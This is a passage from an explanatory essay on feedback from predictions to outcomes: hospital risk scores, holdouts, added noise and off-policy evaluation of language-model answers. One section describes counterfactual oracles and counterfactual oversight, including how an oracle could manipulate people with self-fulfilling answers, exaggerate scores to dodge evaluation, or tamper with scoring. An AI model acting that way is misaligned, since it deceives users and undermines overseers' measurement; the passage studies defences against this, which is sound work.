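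Naive updating does badly because an accurate score distorts the data used to build the next one. Patients therefore suffer from an inaccurate score in at least one of any two successive years. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the combined harm per patient over two successive periods cannot fall below a certain level, however much data the hospital collects.

These results apply to large populations, and a small hospital may do better with an old score. Suppose a perfect score would prevent 20 events per 1,000 patients. If a hospital withholds the score from 2,000 patients, 40 preventable events occur among them. A score fitted to those patients' data misses 0.2 preventable events per 1,000 patients who receive it, while an outdated score misses 1 per 1,000. In a network with 100,000 patients a year, about 60 preventable events occur with withholding and refitting, and 100 with the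 outdated score. With 10,000 patients, the figures are about 42 and 10. The two strategies break even at roughly 50,000 patients.

Drift matters just as much. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that without drift, keeping the old score is better than holding anyone out, though naive updating is still a mistake.

The argument is weakest in the "any other method" row. Almost by definition, a method with a lasting bias causes a total loss proportional to the number of people it serves. The substantive claim is that no method without a holdout can avoid such a bias. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that *f* cannot be worked out from patients' measurements, scores and outcomes alone, because many versions of *f* fit the same data. They concede that records of what doctors did could in principle supply the missing information, but argue that this is harder in practice than it looks.

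### Why scored but untreated patients are no substitute

Patients who received a score but no treatment are a poor substitute for a group whose scores are withheld at random, because the score affects which patients go untreated.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with identical recorded measurements, half have a warning sign that doctors can see but the records omit. Without treatment, 40% of the patients with the sign and 10% of the others will have the event. Treatment lowers the risk for patients with the sign to 10%. When doctors have no score, they notice the sign in only 100 patients and treat those. There are then 10 events among the treated, 160 among the 400 whose sign the doctors missed, and 50 among the 500 without it. The total is 220 events, so *f* is 22%.

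Now suppose a high score makes the doctors look harder, and they treat all 500 patients with the sign. The 500 scored but untreated patients have an event rate of 10%, the same as all 1,000 patients together. A score refitted to the untreated patients would be less than half of *f*, and no better than one refitted naively to all 1,000.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a cleverer method that uses treatment records. The analyst asks doctors how often they would treat such patients without a score, then uses their answers to combine the event rates of treated and untreated patients. In this example, the doctors would correctly say 10%. The observed event rate is 10% in both groups, so the estimate is again 10%. Without the score, 400 of the 900 untreated patients would have had the warning sign, but the hospital's records contain no untreated patients who have it.

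Complete records would not always help either. If doctors follow the score so closely that they treat every patient of a certain kind, nobody can observe how such patients fare untreated. Randomness in the doctors' decisions would solve this, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues think there would have to be a lot of it.

They do accept one kind of natural holdout, the patients of doctors who have chosen not to use the score. This works only if both the patients and the doctors are typical, which is a demanding condition because doctors who decline a new tool may differ from those who adopt it.

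### Who bears the cost of inaccuracy

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend withholding a useful score from some patients on the grounds that a holdout limits the harm from inaccurate predictions to the people in it, whereas all the alternatives give everyone an inaccurate score.

Under the outdated score, each of the network's 100,000 patients has an extra risk of 0.1%. With a holdout, 98,000 patients have an extra risk of 0.02%, and the 2,000 whose scores are withheld have an extra risk of 2%. The holdout lowers the total harm, but those 2,000 patients bear most of what remains. Random selection makes this easier to accept, because each patient's average extra risk before the draw is 0.06%, lower than under the outdated score. The first holdout group has a stronger complaint than later ones, because its members give up the score to benefit next year's patients without having benefited from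 an earlier holdout themselves.

The argument depends on withholding being acceptable. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital must settle for a worse score if it cannot accept even one patient going without one. They regard holdouts as easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, which are not life-threatening and which ordinary care usually finds anyway.

### What happens to models retrained without a holdout

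The most detailed evidence comes from *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), the preprint behind the simulation of 130,000 critical-care patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Vaid and colleagues trained models on these patients' records, then edited the outcomes to imitate doctors acting on the predictions. For instance, when a model correctly predicted a death, they sometimes changed the record to survival. The share of correct warnings that prevented the event ranged from 0 to 75%.

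The simulations covered three kinds of deployment. In one, a hospital repeatedly retrained a mortality model after using it. In another, it used a model for acute kidney injury and later built a mortality model from the resulting records. In the third, it used both models at once, so acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other prediction obsolete. Effective accuracy in the table is the share of all predictions that were both correct and still valid.

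| Deployment | Measure | No influence | With influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality model, retrained once | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death |
| Mortality model built after a kidney model | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 at 5%, 0.54 at 50% |
| Kidney model, both in use | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.33 when doctors acted on 75% of correct warnings |
| Mortality model, both in use | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.35 when doctors acted on 75% of correct warnings |

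Vaid and colleagues set every model to catch 90% of events, so lower specificity means more false alarms. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as the refitted ASPRE score would. Dropping patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, or adding a variable that marked them, did not fully repair the damage, and in the retraining simulation most of the loss in specificity remained.

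It is surprising that preventing so few deaths harmed the model so much. The simulation also assumed that neglect killed 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive, which may have contributed. These patients' records look healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more survivors to reach them. Vaid and colleagues argue that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect. They also note that using a model confounds later measurements of its performance, so some of the apparent loss could come from testing on altered records.

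The simulation shows the harm of retraining on affected outcomes, but it did not test a holdout. Its no-influence baseline had unaffected outcomes for every patient, which is far more data than a holdout would supply. A holdout for one model also would not fully solve the problem of several models operating at once. A patient whose mortality score is withheld may still receive the kidney score, so *f* for the mortality model includes the kidney model's influence. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking which predictions doctors act on. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published version also advises developers to simulate their updating strategy at each site.

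Retraining helped in two newer studies, which seem at first to contradict this. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random admitted patient above a random patient sent home. The AUROC of a model that was never updated fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while with weekly retraining it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. The fixed model's daily error in predicting beds rose from 2.7 to 10.6, while the retrained model's fell from 2.5 to 1.8. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), the average AUROC over six years was 0.875 for a fixed model and 0.893 for one retrained every six months.

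But both studies replayed past records, so the retrained models learned from outcomes that their own predictions could not have affected. This setup is close to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' benchmark. The studies support the assumption that drift is real and that an outdated model predicts less well. They do not show that retraining is safe once doctors act on the predictions, and testing that on a live system would need a comparison group of patients without predictions.

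*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how well a model fitted to one group predicts a wider population when either may react to its predictions. It finds a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, which fits the case for a holdout. But it also finds that retraining on affected samples can improve the guarantees. There is no contradiction, because those guarantees are about people who react to predictions, not about *f*.

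### The same design in AI safety

Concern about manipulative AI also led researchers to random withholding. An oracle, in their usage, is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. Even an oracle could do harm if its training rewards answers that come true, because it could earn the reward with answers that change what people do. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive.

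After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer from everyone. If people are going to read it, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before they do. If the draw hides the answer, an automated process waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. In the notation used above, the reward is

reward = *W* × *S*(*Y*, *A*)

where *S* is a scoring rule that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected outcome, such as −(*Y* − *A*)². Only hidden answers earn anything, and a hidden answer cannot affect the outcome, so the oracle maximizes its expected reward by answering *f*(*x*).

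Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with forecasts of company profits. If nobody sees the forecast, a certain company earns 6. If the forecast is public, the company earns 70% of that plus 60% of the forecast. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, and the company then earns 7.8. A model naively retrained on public forecasts would move from 6 to 7.8, then 8.9, and eventually settle at 10.5. At that point its forecasts are perfectly accurate, but only because investors and customers believe them.

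A related proposal, counterfactual oversight, continuously trains a system on a small random share of its outputs, which an evaluator labels. The random selection happens after the system has produced its output, so the system cannot detect which outputs will be used for training. If it behaves well on those, it should behave well on the rest. A counterfactual oracle is a form of online supervised learning on randomly selected episodes, with the added rule that nobody reads the output in those episodes.

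The safety researchers randomize to remove an incentive. For that, developers must never reward the system for an answer that people read, but they do not need to know the exact probability of withholding. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues randomize to identify a quantity, *f*. To estimate it across a population, analysts need that probability, but they may also use the cases in which the answer was delivered. One holdout can serve both purposes if developers wait until the system has fixed its answer before randomizing, keep withheld answers hidden, log the probability of withholding, and use only the hidden answers to train the system.

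If the probability of withholding an answer (its propensity) depends on the answer itself, a system scored only on withheld answers can reduce its expected penalty by misreporting. Suppose a hospital withholds 20% of risk scores below 50% but only 5% of higher scores, and a patient's true risk is 30%. With squared error as the penalty, an honest answer of 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if withheld, and an answer of 50% has one of 0.25. Multiplied by the probability of withholding, these become 0.042 and 0.0125, so a system that minimizes its penalty would exaggerate the risk to be scored less often. Dividing each penalty by the propensity, the same weighting that corrects the statistics, restores the expected penalties to 0.21 and 0.25 and removes the incentive to exaggerate.

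The safety argument depends on Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumption that the system cannot tamper with the automated scoring. Random withholding also does not prevent a trained system from pursuing something other than the reward that shaped it. The design restricts the questions people can ask, too. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced.

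### Predicting what happens when people read the answer

Critics can object that a model trained only on unread answers doesn't predict what happens when people read them. In the company example, the oracle's error falls to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. Hospitals face the same difficulty. *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions* (2018) is the protocol for a study of heart-failure patients in which physicians don't see the model's predictions. According to the protocol, the study therefore cannot estimate how the model would perform once physicians used it.

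That study withholds every prediction, whereas a random holdout leaves most people with an answer. Analysts can then fit *f* to the withheld cases and *g* to the delivered ones. Where the propensities vary, they weight each delivered case by 1/(1 − *e*(*X*)), the inverse of its probability of delivery. Fitting *g* requires no further withholding, and its estimate is usually more precise than that of *f* because the delivered group is larger.

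A doctor considering aspirin needs *f*, while a manager planning next month's beds needs *g*, because most of next month's patients will have scores. Developers should keep the model of *g* separate from the system that writes the answers, because if they trained that system to make its delivered forecasts come true, a self-fulfilling 10.5 would again score perfectly.

An estimate of *g* also applies only to the answers that people actually received. This is less of a problem with a holdout than with naive retraining, because each new score estimates *f* and so should differ from the last only by drift and estimation error. Last year's *g* therefore remains a rough guide. But if the company's published forecast has always been 6, there is no record of what it would earn after a forecast of 8. To find out, the forecaster would have to publish different numbers for similar companies.

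## The case for varying answers slightly instead of withholding them

Some systems cannot withhold answers without disrupting other programs. In a large software company, one program's prediction is often an input to several others, and nobody may have decided what those programs should do without it. Varying the answers slightly avoids this problem because the system still gives an answer every time, and each answer is only a little worse than the best it could have given.

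*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes the kind of problem that led to this method. A classifier estimates the probability that a search query has commercial intent, partly from the price advertisers pay per click. Another team starts fetching more ads for queries with high scores. More ads then compete in the auction, and the price per click rises. A week later the classifier gives the same query an even higher score, although nobody has retrained it, because its earlier output changed its inputs.

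If engineers knew every route by which a score could affect later scores, they could switch those routes off in small experiments. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed the method in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) for systems where so many classifiers feed into one another that nobody knows all the routes.

### How added noise reveals influence

The outcome *Y* here is the model's own next prediction, made from fresh inputs. Wager and colleagues assume that publishing a prediction *a* shifts it by an amount that depends only on *a*:

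*Y*(*a*) = *Y*(no answer) + *φ*(*a*)

They call *φ* the feedback function. In the simplest case it is a straight line through zero, *φ*(*a*) = *βa*. If *β* = 0.1, raising a published prediction by 1 raises the next one by 0.1.

Comparing successive predictions cannot reveal *β*, because a query that was commercial last week is usually commercial this week as well. The operator therefore publishes *A* + *ν* instead of *A*, where *ν* is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The next prediction is then

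*Y* = *Y*(no answer) + *βA* + *βν*

The noise *ν* came from a random number generator, so it can be related to *Y* only through the published prediction. The least-squares estimate of the slope is

estimate of *β* = Cov(*Y*, *ν*) / Var(*ν*)

The operator must record both *A* and *ν* and let other teams see only the sum *A* + *ν*. If another program can read the original *A*, some of its influence will bypass the noise.

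Theorem 1 in the paper gives the precision. With *n* independent cases from one period, the estimate is approximately normal around the true *β*, with variance

*s*² / (*n* × *σ*²)

where *s*, the natural noise, is the standard deviation that the next predictions would have had without the added noise. With 100,000 cases and natural noise of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.006 if the added noise is 0.25, and about 0.016 if it is 0.1. A slope of 0.05 would be eight standard errors from zero in the first case and three in the second.

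These figures are in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), the scale Wager and colleagues used in their tests. Adding 0.25 to the log-odds of a 10% prediction raises it to 12.5%, and adding 0.1 raises it to 10.9%.

Predictions usually differ between cases by much more than 0.5. If their standard deviation is 2, the standard error with added noise of 0.25 rises from 0.006 to 0.025. But most of that spread is predictable, since a high score this week makes a high score next week likely. Theorem 2 shows that the analyst can forecast the next prediction from the current one and subtract that forecast from the actual next prediction. Only the remaining variation counts as natural noise, and if its standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error returns to 0.006.

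Real feedback is seldom a straight line. A program may fetch extra ads only when a score passes a threshold, which puts a jump in *φ*. For such cases, the analyst first estimates *μ*(*A*), the average next prediction for each original prediction, and then fits a flexible curve *φ* to

*Y* − *μ*(*A*) = *φ*(*A* + *ν*) − E[*φ*(*A* + *ν*) | *A*] + error

The noise in each case covers only a narrow range of predictions, so each case shows how *φ* changes within that range. Because different cases start from different predictions, the analyst can join these local changes into one curve over the whole range of published predictions.

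### What the tests showed

Wager and colleagues ran a pilot on a search-engine classifier that Google was about to connect more closely to other systems. They took about 100,000 real data points from the logs, fitted the classifier to half of them, and simulated feedback by altering the other half with about six invented rules. A typical rule raised an input by a random amount if that input was already high and the published log-odds were above zero.

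Over five simulated periods with added noise of 0.1, the method recovered the shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. The test was demanding because the rules broke the additive assumption, but the researchers did tell the method where to look for a jump, which helped it. They thought they could do the same for the real system, but an operator looking for unknown routes may not know where the thresholds are.

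They also simulated six known feedback functions, including one with no feedback, using 100,000 cases, natural noise of 0.5 and added noise of 0.25. The method fitted all six well, but less precisely for high predicted probabilities, where there were few cases. Neither test shows how well the method finds feedback that people and programs produce in a live system.

### How much noise to add

More noise measures the feedback better but makes the published predictions worse. Wager and colleagues leave the best level as an open question, but for linear feedback their formula for the expected squared error gives an answer. If the operator estimates *β* and subtracts the feedback, the loss per case is

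loss = *M* × *s*² / (*n* × *σ*²) + *σ*²

where *M* is the average squared prediction. The first term is the error left by an imprecise correction, and the second is the damage done by the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to *σ*² to zero gives

best *σ*² = *s* × √(*M*/*n*)

At that level the two terms are equal, and the loss is

smallest loss = 2*s* × √(*M*/*n*)

The remaining loss therefore shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of *n*. With 100,000 cases, *s* = 0.5 and *M* = 4, the best noise level is 0.056, which gives a loss of 0.0063. Noise of 0.1 would give a loss of 0.011, and noise of 0.25 would give 0.063. With 100 times as many cases, the smallest loss falls to a tenth and the best noise level to about a third. Ignoring the feedback gives a loss of *β*² × *M*, so with 100,000 cases, correcting for it reduces the loss only if the slope is steeper than about 0.04.

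The formula covers one period. If the operator expects the feedback to stay the same for a year, it is better to add more noise in a single week and use that week's estimate in all 52. The best noise level is then 0.15, and the loss over the year is 0.046, compared with 0.33 for making a new estimate each week. But other teams may change how they use the predictions during the year, and without fresh noise the operator would not notice.

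In a simulation by Chamandy and colleagues, with 100,000 predictions a week for 52 weeks, noise of 0.7 worked better than 0.1 or 1.3. With 0.1, the early predictions were about as inaccurate as uncorrected ones, and with 1.3, the later predictions never made up for the bad start. The best level was much higher than 0.056, probably because the predictions grew by roughly 15% a week, so *M* soon became very large.

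Adding noise spreads the harm done by learning more evenly than withholding does, but it cannot make the total harm arbitrarily small for a given precision. For a standard error of 0.01 with *s* = 0.5, Theorem 1 requires *n* × *σ*² to equal 2,500. The operator can add noise with *σ* = 0.16 to 100,000 predictions or *σ* = 0.016 to 10 million. If harm is proportional to squared error, the total is the same either way, but each person's share is smaller when the noise is spread over more predictions.

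Squared error is a reasonable measure of the harm from noise when the noise is small. Suppose doctors prescribe aspirin above a certain risk score. The noise changes the decision only for mothers close to the threshold, and if the threshold is well chosen, the decision matters little for them. Halving the noise halves both the number of changed decisions and the average harm from each, so the total harm falls to a quarter. An ethics committee may also find it much easier to approve adding a little noise to everyone's score than withholding the score from some mothers.

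### The level that noise cannot reveal

In this example, the mothers near the threshold are also the only ones we can learn anything about by adding noise. A mother with a score of 60% gets aspirin whether the published figure is 58% or 62%, so the noise has no effect on her outcome, although the score has cut her risk from 60% to 2%. The slope can therefore be zero even when the score's influence is very large.

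The additive model gets around this by measuring the jump in outcomes at the threshold and assuming that aspirin lowers every mother's risk by the same amount. That would be a mistake here, because the risk of a mother at 60% can fall much further than that of a mother near the threshold.

Even if the additive model is exactly right, we cannot learn the level of *φ* from the noise. Adding 3 to *φ* everywhere and subtracting 3 from every no-answer outcome leaves every observable outcome unchanged, so no amount of data would distinguish the two versions. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the intercept. Wager and colleagues acknowledge the problem and set the average feedback to zero, a choice they describe as rather arbitrary.

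The invented company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle example earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if the forecast is public. An analyst who publishes forecasts scattered around 8 will find that the company earns 9 on average, and that each extra 1 in the forecast adds 0.6 to earnings. The analyst can then predict earnings of 9.3 after a forecast of 8.5, but can't learn from these results that the company would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast.

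An analyst who estimated the no-answer outcome by extending the line down to a forecast of zero would get 4.2 instead of 6. The line is correct, but a forecast of zero is still an answer, and an unfavorable one, so its effect differs from that of giving no answer. The line reaches 6 at a forecast of 3, but the analyst couldn't identify that point from the data.

Extrapolation is safer when some answers clearly have the same effect as silence. Suppose the only user of a score is a program that fetches extra ads when the score is above a threshold. Below the threshold, the program does what it would have done without a score, so the analyst can set *φ* to zero there and measure the rest of the curve relative to that point. People are less predictable, and a doctor who reads "low risk" may be less careful than one who has no score and relies on a physical examination.

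Small variations work well for detecting influence and for estimating *g*, the outcome with an answer, for answers slightly different from those the system now gives. Estimating *f*, the outcome without an answer, also requires a holdout or an assumption to set its level. Under the additive model, the holdout is needed to estimate only one constant, so the two designs work well together.

### When the answer is a text

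A language model makes random variation easy to obtain. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually draws each from a probability distribution, so the same question can lead to many different answers. The operator can log the probabilities and, in principle, use importance weights to estimate what would have happened under a newer model. The weight of a whole answer is

weight = product over its tokens of (new model's probability / old model's probability)

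If the token weights are independent and each has an average square (second moment) of 1.05, the average square of the whole weight is 1.05 raised to the number of tokens. A small difference between the models is enough to produce 1.05 per token. For example, the old model might choose between two words with equal probability while the new one chooses between them 61% to 39%.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. When the weights average 1, it is roughly the number of cases divided by the average squared weight.

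| Tokens in the answer | Average squared weight | Effective sample from 1 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 377,000 |
| 50 | 11 | 87,000 |
| 100 | 132 | 7,600 |
| 200 | 17,000 | 58 |

An answer of 200 tokens is only a few short paragraphs. Real token weights are not independent, so the exact figures will differ, but the growth with length is a serious obstacle. Nearly all the sampled weights are close to zero, and a very rare, enormous one keeps the average at 1. A doubly robust estimator has the same problem, because its correction is close to zero in most samples, which leaves only the outcome model, and enormous in a few.

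Withholding avoids this problem because it takes one random choice with one logged probability, however long the answer would have been. Sampling different texts also doesn't show what would happen with no answer, because even a refusal is a text that people may act on.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested importance weights on real text. They logged the answers of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and tried to estimate from them the quality of four other configurations. For three of these (a larger model, a changed prompt and a deliberately unhelpful system), the effective sample size was 0.4–0.7% of the logs, or about 20 to 35 answers.

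The fourth configuration was an exact copy of the logging model, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample 100%. The effective sample was 26%. The researchers had computed the probabilities afterwards by feeding the finished answers back to the models through a commercial service, and they suspect that small differences in how it split the text into tokens and rounded numbers caused the shortfall. An operator can avoid recalculating the old model's probabilities by logging them as the model writes. The new model's probabilities still have to be calculated afterwards, because it never wrote the logged text.

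Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample above 80% but hardly helped identify the better of two configurations. The smoothed estimator was right 47% of the time, about chance, and self-normalized weighting was right 38% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to a lack of overlap. For the three configurations that really differed, only 19–49% of the logged answers resembled what the new system would typically write, and smoothing cannot add the missing kinds of answer.

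The paper's preferred method was right 94% of the time. It generates new answers, has a cheap AI judge grade them, and calibrates those grades against a smaller set from a better judge. This is a good way to measure the quality of a text, but it helps much less with measuring influence, because no judge can observe whether a patient would have gone to hospital after reading an answer they never saw.

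### Choosing among a few prepared answers

The most dependable remedy is to randomize over fewer options. A health service might write five versions of a warning and choose one for each patient at random, with equal probability, so that no weight can exceed 5. The same limit holds if the service randomizes among five prompts for different kinds of answer, because the probability of the language model's text given the prompt is the same under the old and new rules and cancels out of the weight.

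The analyst does not have to assume anything about which texts are similar. But the results apply only to rules that choose among these options, and the language model behind the prompts must stay the same. If the operator makes silence one of the options, the experiment includes a holdout, and the analyst can also estimate *f*.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses this kind of reduction for a coaching chatbot, treating each turn of a conversation as a choice of tool and style instead of text. The weights stayed manageable, with at most 0.29% clipped at a limit of 50. However, the researchers reconstructed the propensities with a fitted model instead of logging them, so unrecorded reasons for a choice could bias the estimates. They also evaluated each turn separately and do not claim to measure the effect of a whole conversation.

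An operator can also randomize which model answers. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies a setting where users normally pick their own model, which confounds the logs, but a small experiment assigns models at random. Jin and Syrgkanis use the experiment to learn how outcomes depend on the question and the answer's text. They then rerun each model on stored questions and average the predicted outcomes over the texts it produces. They prove that the experiment and the reruns together identify each model's causal value, while the confounded logs can only make the estimate more precise.

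The proof needs several assumptions besides randomization. The reruns must reproduce what the model would have written in use, and the experiment must include texts of the same kinds. The model must affect outcomes only through its text, and the user's unrecorded traits must not affect that text except through the question. This last condition fails in a long conversation, where users steer the model with their replies. The outcome and population in the experiment must also be the ones the operator cares about.

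Jin and Syrgkanis tested several estimators on news summaries by 20 models, with simulated users and logs. They measured regret, which is the best model's score minus the recommended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,000 confounded log records and 20 randomized cases, using the experiment alone gave a regret of 0.017, while pooling it with the logs gave 0.013. With 200 randomized cases, the experiment alone gave 0.012. But the confounded logs alone also gave 0.013, so this test provides little evidence about how much damage confounding can do.

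### Treating similar answers as one

If the operator wants to keep free-form text, the analyst can group answers by meaning and weight the groups. Suppose an old model recommends seeing a doctor in 50% of its answers and resting at home in the rest, and a new model would recommend a doctor in 80%. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for "doctor" and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for "rest". The average squared weight over the old model's answers is only 1.36, regardless of how long the answers are.

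The analyst must assume that all answers in a group have the same effect, or at least that both models write the same mixture of them. Suppose half of the old model's "doctor" answers are "go today" and half are "go when convenient". 30% of people enter hospital after the first kind, 10% after the second, and 5% after "rest" answers. If the new model recommends a doctor 80% of the time, and always writes "go today" when it does, its true admission rate is 25%, but weighting the old model's averages for the two groups gives 17%.

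Splitting "doctor" into its two versions removes the bias but raises the weight of "go today" to 0.8/0.25 = 3.2. The average squared weight rises from 1.36 to 2.64, which cuts the effective sample size by about half. Analysts face this trade-off between bias and precision whenever they decide how finely to divide the answers.

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, give the general theory. An embedding is a description of an action by a few features or numbers, such as the genre of a film. They replace the probability of an action with the probability of its embedding *e*:

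weight = P(*e* | *x*, new rule) / P(*e* | *x*, old rule)

In their small example with three actions, the old rule never chooses one action that the new rule chooses 20% of the time, so ordinary IPW is biased. Another action has a weight of 4. All three actions can produce the same three embeddings, so weighting by embedding restores overlap. The largest weight also falls from 4 to 1.5, and the other two embedding weights are 0.55 and 1.2.

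The estimate is unbiased if every embedding the new rule can produce has some probability under the old rule and the action affects the outcome only through the embedding. Saito and Joachims show that when the second condition fails, the bias grows with the action's remaining direct effect and with the difference between the rules. The bias is small if the embedding nearly identifies the action, but then the weights become large again. Saito and Joachims sometimes recommend dropping features, because the fall in variance can outweigh the added bias. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) proposes learning the features from the logs, since good ones are often hard to specify in advance.

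Two text answers rarely have exactly the same embedding, so the analyst has to decide how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) choose a prompt at random, then weight each result by how likely the old and new rules are to produce a sentence similar to the logged one. A wider definition of "similar" lowers the variance and raises the bias.

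They tested this by learning from 50,000 records which of 1,000 prompts to use for personalized film descriptions. On average, the selected prompts improved the descriptions about five times as much as those found by other methods, but the reactions came from a model trained on past film ratings, not from real users. In a simpler simulation, the method did better with 500 records than its competitors did with 8,000.

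Grouping answers still requires probabilities. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of every text in it, and *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this sum is intractable when a model can write anything. Its experiments therefore score one standard wording of each action as a stand-in. The old model in those experiments also always chose the most likely token, so its true probabilities were 0 or 1, and the recorded likelihoods were not propensities. An operator who wants usable logs must have the model sample its answers.

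*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) weights old answers by comparing embeddings instead of using probabilities. It takes old answers that humans have graded and new answers that they haven't, and weights the old ones so that, as a group, their embeddings resemble those of the new ones as closely as possible. In the simplest version, each old answer's weight is the share of new answers that are closer to it than to any other old answer. The final estimate is the average grade that AI judges give the new answers, plus the weighted average of the judges' errors on the old ones.

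The table gives the average error in estimating how often people would prefer a model's answers to its competitors', on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights alone | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| AI judges, unweighted correction | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| AI judges, corrected by similarity | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |

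Similarity weighting had the smallest error in every column, though its lead for Claude was small compared with the variation between runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to importance weights, because Xiang and colleagues had no token probabilities and had to estimate the weights with a classifier. When they used simple word counts instead of embeddings for the two GPT models, the doubly robust estimator won one of four comparisons and tied another.

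The method needs overlap between the embeddings, and the judges' errors must change smoothly between similar texts. Even then, the guaranteed rate of improvement can be very slow. If the embeddings vary in 10 independent directions, halving the part of the error that depends on the number of graded answers can take about 1,000 times as many graded answers. Smoothness is also harder to defend for outcomes in the world than for grades. "Take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" are nearly the same sentence, and if an embedding places them close together, the method would use the outcomes of one to estimate those of the other.

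## The case for modelling the influence without deliberate randomization

Withholding answers and adding noise to them both give some people less than the system's best answer. A third group of researchers would rather work from ordinary records. A risk score affects a patient only through what a doctor does, and hospitals record much of that. With a good causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others, an analyst could remove the answer's influence by calculation, without anyone having to receive a worse answer.

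This approach also suits people who can't randomize. Regulators and outside researchers may obtain a platform's records, but they can't change what it shows. Lenders could learn how interest rates affect repayment by assigning rates at random, but regulation prevents this, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022).

### What deterministic answers hide

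Mendler-Dünner and colleagues want to know how the outcome responds to each possible answer:

*r*(*x*, *a*) = E[*Y*(*a*) | *X* = *x*]

where *Y*(*a*) is the outcome if the system delivers the answer *a*. Their method is an ordinary prediction model with one extra input. It predicts the outcome from the context and the recorded answer together, and the analyst then feeds in a new system's answers to see what would follow from them.

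The method needs a record of the answers. Suppose that raising the answer by 1 raises the outcome by *α*. An analyst who fits a model without the answers, and uses it after a new system has replaced the old one, adds this much to the average squared error:

extra error = *α*² × average squared difference between the two systems' answers

More data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

Recording the answers is not enough. Most systems always give the same answer in the same context, so their records never contain one context with two different answers. A model in which the outcome depends only on the context therefore fits these records exactly as well as the true model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that no method can recover *r* from such records without further assumptions.

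They demonstrated the problem with Census data on income, generating 200,000 outcomes from an equation with a known influence. When the answers came from a deterministic linear score, the fitted model attributed the outcomes entirely to the answer rather than the context. It fitted the old records well but failed under a new system. Its error was larger than that of a model trained without the answers, so adding deterministic answers as an input can make predictions worse.

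### Getting variation from the system's own quirks

Noise in the answers solves the problem, whether the operator adds it to measure influence or for another reason, such as protecting privacy. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also identify two solutions that work with deterministic answers.

One approach relies on the score being a more complicated function of the measurements than the underlying risk is. Suppose a measurement *x* runs from 0 to 1, the underlying risk is 0.8*x*, and a score of *a* lowers the risk by 0.5*a*. If the score is 0.8*x*, the recorded risk is 0.4*x*, the same as if the underlying risk were 0.4*x* and the score had no effect. But if the score is *x*², the recorded risk is 0.8*x* − 0.5*x*². An analyst who knows that the underlying risk is a straight line can attribute the curvature to the score and recover the 0.5.

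The analyst cannot confirm from the records that the underlying risk is a straight line. If the risk were 0.8*x* − 0.3*x*², and the score lowered it by only 0.2*a*, the records would be identical and the analyst would overstate the influence by a factor of 2.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect the condition to hold often, because modern models are usually more flexible than the relationships they describe. But developers train a score to match the true risk, and the closer the match, the less bend there is to learn from.

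The other solution uses answers that change abruptly, such as from "low risk" below a cutoff to "high risk" above it. Patients just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in their outcomes is due to the answer. This shows the influence only at the cutoff, and to extend the estimate to all patients, the analyst must assume that the context and the answer have separate effects that add up.

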